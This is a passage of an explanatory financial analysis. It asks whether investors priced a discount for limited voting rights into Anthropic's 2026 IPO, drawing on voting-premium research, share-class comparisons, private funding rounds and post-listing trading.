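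A vote is worth most when someone wants control of a company and might have to buy votes to get it. In *The Value of the Voting Right* (1994), the economist Luigi Zingales found that voting shares on the Milan stock exchange cost 82% more than non-voting ones on average. He attributed this to the large benefits that people who controlled Italian companies could take for themselves, and to the chance that small shareholders' votes would decide who controlled a company. The next year, in *What Determines the Value of Corporate Votes?*, he found an average premium of about 10% in the United States.

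Tatiana Nenova compared 661 companies in 18 countries for *The Value of Corporate Voting Rights and Control* (2003). She estimated that a controlling block of votes was worth about 2% of a company's market value in the United States, 29% in Italy, 36% in Mexico and less than 1% in Denmark. Differences in law and in company charters explained about two-thirds of the variation between countries.

Her percentages look smaller than those of Zingales because they measure the value of half the votes as a share of the company's market value, rather than the price gap between the two classes. Suppose the company in the example above has 100 shares of each class. The price gap is 5%, but half the votes would be worth $250 (50 votes at $5 each), or about 1.2% of the company's $20,500 market value.

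Alphabet, Google's parent company, is the most useful comparison for Anthropic. It has two listed classes of shares: Class A, with one vote per share, and Class C, with none. When Google created the non-voting shares in 2014, it had agreed to compensate their holders if the shares traded more than 1% below the voting shares over the first year. The discount exceeded 1%, and Google paid about $522 million. In recent years the two classes have usually traded within about 1% of each other, and the non-voting shares have often been the more expensive.

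Alphabet's founders hold a majority of the votes through a third class of shares, so nobody can win control by buying the ordinary voting shares. Anthropic's founders also hold a majority, which suggests that the vote on a Class A share should also be worth close to nothing.

### Why Anthropic has no such pair

Lichtenberg pointed out that only one of Anthropic's five classes of common stock was for sale in the IPO. Class N lacks only the vote, so it would be an ideal comparison if it traded. But a member of the public who bought a Class N share would generally receive a Class A share instead, so Class N cannot have its own market price.

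Anthropic's board had to value some Class N stock in the autumn, when the company matched shares employees had donated to charity. Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* divided the match's $2 billion cost by the roughly 28 million Class N shares Anthropic gave and got $71.43 a share as of 30 September. On 9 October, Nasdaq Private Market, which arranges sales of private companies' shares, indicated a price of $85.10.

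The board's figure was 16% lower. The board had applied a "discount for lack of marketability" because nobody could yet sell the shares on an exchange, and the two prices are nine days apart, so it would be wrong to call the gap a discount for lack of control. If anything, the rules of the matching plan imply that votes have no value, since Anthropic gives more recent recruits one non-voting share for each share they donate.

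The private funding rounds may contain a better test. Forge splits the main part of Series H into two sets of shares, one of $41.3 billion and the other of $18.2 billion. Both cost $589.01 a share and had the same financial terms. Series G has a similar pair at $259.14. The shares were probably split because one set had votes and the other didn't, as in Series C. If so, investors paid the same price with or without a vote, even though votes still counted towards an override of the Trust. But Forge doesn't list voting rights, so the two sets in each pair might differ in some other way.

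Amazon bought some of its nonvoting Anthropic stock at a discount that could be mistaken for an allowance for the missing votes. Forge records that Amazon obtained Series E stock at $56.09, $53.28 and $50.48 a share. The lower prices are 5% and 10% below the $56.09 that other new investors paid. These discounts may instead come from convertible notes, which often let the lender buy shares below the next round's price as a reward for providing the money early. Amazon also bought about 12.7 million of the shares at the full price, which makes an allowance for missing votes less likely.

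### The same price for the placement and the IPO

Anthropic's suppliers and partners bought $26 billion of non-voting Class N stock in the private placement at $83 a share, the same price the public paid for Class A. This is the closest thing to a direct test of how much investors valued a vote at Anthropic. If a vote had been worth as much as the American average that Zingales found, a Class N share would have been worth about $75.50, and the buyers would have overpaid by about $2.4 billion on their 313 million shares.

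The buyers didn't insist on a discount for the shares' lack of voting power. They might have thought the vote was worthless, but there are several other reasons why they might have accepted the full price.

Like Amazon, these investors give up the vote only while they own the stock. An investor who planned to hold for decades would therefore lose more than one who planned to sell within two years.

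Voting rights would also have given the placement buyers very little influence. If they had received Class A shares instead, they would together have held about 2% of the general vote, against the founders' 50.1%. We therefore can't infer from the equal price what the buyers would have paid for votes that could change a decision.

The buyers' other dealings with Anthropic may also have affected the price they accepted. Google's $10 billion counted towards money it had already promised. Broadcom bought about $1 billion of stock, according to Zinner, while also leasing equipment to Anthropic and offering to lend it money for the rent. If Broadcom overpaid by 10% for its shares, it would have lost about $91 million, less than a tenth of 1% of the $161.2 billion that Anthropic has agreed to pay it in leases. A company in that position might forgo a small discount to stay on good terms with its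 customer.

The IPO price was also lower than the first day's closing price of $97.17. At that close, a Class N share could have been worth 14% less than a Class A share and still have been worth more than $83. The placement buyers couldn't count on such a gain, though, and the market price fell below $83 the following week. Unlike the public, the placement buyers also faced limits on resale, since American securities law normally restricts the resale of privately placed stock for at least six months.

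Even a perfect comparison between Class A and Class N would miss any discount that applies to both. If investors thought that control by the founders and the Trust made the whole company worth 10% less, both classes would fall by 10% and the gap between them would still be zero. The placement is some evidence that one vote at Anthropic is worth very little, but it can't measure what investors lose because the founders and the Trust hold control.

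### What the private investors got instead

Investors in the private rounds had financial protections that public investors don't have. According to Forge, Series H shares had the standard liquidation preference of one times the purchase price, which protects holders if the company is sold at a low price.

Suppose a fund put $1 billion into Series H at the $965 billion valuation, and a buyer then took over Anthropic for $300 billion. If every stockholder shared equally, the fund would receive about $311 million. With the preference, it would get its whole $1 billion back, because the preferred investors had put in well under $300 billion in total and the sale would bring in enough to repay them all.

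The shares also carried a 6% dividend, or $60 million a year for that fund. But the dividend was non-cumulative, so if the board did not declare it one year, investors had no claim to it later. The dividend right was probably worth little because the company was spending heavily on computing power.

These were standard venture terms, with no extra compensation for giving up control. Investors could have asked for compensation in the form of a right to twice their money back, or a participating preference, which would return their money and also give them a share of the rest. They got neither in any round from Series A to Series H. They may have asked for a lower share price instead, but the financial terms show no sign of a discount for lack of control.

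The preferences ended at the listing, when the old preferred stock became Class A or Class N. A buyer in the IPO therefore had less protection against a low sale price than a Series H investor had six months earlier. In return, the buyer got a share that was easy to sell.

### From $589.01 to $83

Series H investors paid $589.01 a share, equivalent to $58.90 after the ten-for-one split that Protos dates to 17 September 2026. The IPO price of $83 was therefore about 41% higher. Comparing it with the unadjusted Series H price would wrongly suggest that the shares lost 86% of their value.

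| Date | Price per share, adjusted for the split | What the price was |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $5.61 | Series E |
| September 2025 | $14.10 | Series F |
| February 2026 | $25.91 | Series G |
| May 2026 | $58.90 | Series H |
| After June 2026 | About $64 | Board's value for stock awards to staff |
| 30 September 2026 | About $71.43 | Board's value for donated Class N stock |
| 9 October 2026 | $85.10 | Nasdaq Private Market indication |
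| 18 November 2026 | $83.00 | IPO |
| 19 November 2026 | $97.17 | First-day close |
| 3 December 2026 | $121.04 | Close |

The price more than doubled between Series G and Series H, and then rose much more slowly until the IPO. Anthropic's growth slowed too. Its annual revenue rate went from $14 billion in February to $47 billion in late May, while third-quarter revenue was less than 50% above the second quarter's. This may explain the slower rise in price better than the founders' special share, which Anthropic added during the same period.

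Investors paid about as much for each dollar of revenue after the founders took control of the general vote as they had before. In June, PitchBook's *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026), an analyst's note from a company that researches private markets, put the Series H valuation at 20.5 times annual revenue. At $83 each, the 16.9 billion shares that Protos counted before the offering were worth about $1.4 trillion, or roughly 21 times annualized third-quarter revenue. The comparison is rough, because the June figure uses Anthropic's own estimate of its current sales rate and the later one uses a full quarter's sales. Still, it suggests that investors did not apply a large discount for their lack of control, unless they had become more optimistic about something else.

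OpenAI is of limited use as a comparison because a non-profit foundation has special rights over it, so its investors also have limited control. It was reportedly seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion before new money, on annualised revenue of $50 billion, according to The Paypers. That is 25 times revenue, a somewhat higher multiple than investors paid for Anthropic. The two companies also count revenue differently. PitchBook notes that Anthropic includes everything customers spend on Claude through cloud resellers, before the resellers take their cut, which makes its shares look cheaper relative to revenue.

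### Warnings that the limits could cost investors

In the draft that The Straits Times quotes, Anthropic warned investors that its governance could lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests, which "may negatively impact the value of our Class A common stock". Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so investors could not judge from the warning how large or likely a loss was.

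Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, published the day after the company filed confidentially in June, said that public-benefit status "could cause some investors to discount the stock", especially if the status became an issue again, as it arguably had during the dispute with the Pentagon. But it also said that most institutions would probably buy shares in all the big AI companies. Institutions that did so would invest in Anthropic whether or not they liked its voting rules.

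PitchBook came closest to quantifying the risk. It scored Anthropic's governance 8.0 out of 10 and said the score could end up between 5.5 and 8.5 after the prospectus came out. That was the widest range among its five scores, and most of it was below 8.0. PitchBook called governance a structural risk because it didn't yet know whether the Trust would keep its status or whether a dual-class structure would give Dario and Daniela Amodei control.

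Governance made up a fifth of the company's overall score, so a drop in the governance score from 8.0 to 5.5 would have cut the overall score by half a point, from 8.2 to 7.7. PitchBook calculated that investors were paying $117.7 billion for each point, which would make half a point worth about $59 billion, or 6% of the Series H valuation. But PitchBook offered the per-point figure only to compare companies and didn't claim that the share price would move in line with the score.

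Its estimates of fair value depended on profit margins and future revenue:

| PitchBook's case | Gross margin | Revenue in 2030 | Fair value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bear | Below 35% | $150bn–$200bn | $180bn–$290bn |
| Base | 40%–50% | $250bn–$350bn | $550bn–$875bn |
| Bull | 55% or more | $400bn–$500bn | $1.15tn–$1.65tn |

The top of the bull case is about $1.47 trillion above the bottom of the bear case, roughly 25 times the $59 billion effect of a poor governance score. Investors could therefore have cared quite a lot about governance without a detectable effect on the price.

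Analysts who published valuations after the listing also disagreed widely. The Tech Portal reported that Morningstar put the shares' fair value at $92, while Melius Research set a two-year target of $155. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Price Up 8.3%* lists targets of $105 from CLSA, $120 from Wedbush and $150 from Oppenheimer. It gives an average target of $144.38, with 13 analysts recommending the shares and three neutral.

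Analysts gave mostly business reasons. Baird expected companies to adopt more AI in 2027, according to UA.News' *Anthropic shares rise 8% after volatile Nasdaq debut*, and New Street thought the AI market would eventually be ten times the size of the cloud computing market. None of these published summaries mentions a deduction for weak voting rights, though an analyst could have included one in a valuation without listing it separately.

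### The fall from $2 trillion

In early October, prospective buyers thought Anthropic might be worth up to $2 trillion. At $83 a share, its fully diluted value was about $1.5 trillion. The founders' special share might seem to explain the $500 billion difference.

The timing doesn't fit that explanation very well. Reuters had described Founder LLC and its 50.1% of the votes on 28 September, and The Information had reported on the plan earlier, so investors who talked about a $2 trillion valuation in October could already have known about it. On 26 October, when Anthropic published the full prospectus, Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows Customers Paying Over $1M A Year* still cited a Wall Street Journal report of a possible valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion.

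The Paypers attributes the fall to two other events. Investors lowered their estimates to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after a company briefing on its finances in late October. On 5 November the Nasdaq 100, an index of large Nasdaq companies, fell 6.4%, and investors began to discuss $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion, with some considering $1.1 trillion. Neither explanation involves voting rights, although some investors may also have read the prospectus's governance pages at about the same time.

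The $2 trillion figure also came more from talk than from actual prices. The $85.10 indicated on 9 October implied a value of about $1.5 trillion, close to the value implied by the IPO price six weeks later. After Anthropic set a range of $70 to $78 on 10 November, demand was strong enough for it to sell more shares than planned, at a price above the range. Buyers who were seriously put off by the lack of control could easily have stayed away.

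### Trading since the listing

The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, reached about $115 and closed at $97.17, 17% above the IPO price. American IPOs since 1980 have gained roughly 19% on average on their first day, so the rise isn't evidence of unusual enthusiasm or worry. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) noted that US stock indexes hit seven-month lows the same day. Anthropic might have closed higher in a calmer market, whatever investors thought of the Trust.

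The share price closed at $88.91 the next day, according to Zinner. CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* reports that it fell below $83 on 24 November and touched $73.85 a day later. By 3 December it had closed at $121.04.

The shares rose 64% in the eight days from the low to that close, adding about $640 billion to Anthropic's market value. The founders' share, the Trust's powers and the public-benefit charter were the same at both prices. A 10% control discount would have been worth about $110 billion at the IPO price, or about a sixth of that rise.

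Early selling may help explain the fall. From the first day, non-founder insiders could sell about 315 million shares, worth roughly $26 billion at the IPO price, according to Mint's *Anthropic made record $81.3bn in IPO, but where the money is going*. CoinGape's *Anthropic Stock Surges Nearly 9%, Reaches New All-Time High* linked the recovery to the company's research on encryption and to hopes that it would soon join the Nasdaq-100. Funds that track the index would then have to buy the shares, whatever the company's voting rules.

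### Why the prices cannot settle the matter

A share price combines expected profits, the mood of the market and any discount for lack of control. An investor who agreed with Morningstar's value of $92 and took off 10% for the weak vote would have paid about $83, but so would one who expected slightly lower profits and didn't care about votes. We can't tell from the IPO price which of the two was the typical buyer.

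Governance may also affect profits. Customers and talented researchers might prefer a company whose investors can't easily change its safety policies, and the filing describes AI capability and safety as "mutually reinforcing" at Anthropic. If that is right, the limits could raise the share price by improving results and lower it by weakening stockholders' rights. A price with no discount could mean that investors ignored the limits or thought the two effects roughly cancelled out.

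A sudden change in the rules would make a better test. If the Trust unexpectedly lost its right to elect directors, for example, researchers could compare Anthropic's shares with those of similar companies over the next few hours. The creation of the founders' share can't be tested this way because the news came out gradually, while the company was private and its shares had no continuous market price. The few available prices rose from about $64 to $85.10 over the summer and early autumn. There was no obvious fall when investors learned of the plan, but sales were growing at the same time, which could have hidden one.

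A low share price might not change Anthropic's decisions much. Mint, summarising a Financial Times analysis, suggests management may care more about funding long-term AI development than about a weak share price, particularly with about $250 billion in hand. At most companies, a long slump in the share price would attract a takeover bid or a campaign to replace the board. Anthropic's stockholders could sell, but the lower price wouldn't give the buyers any more votes.
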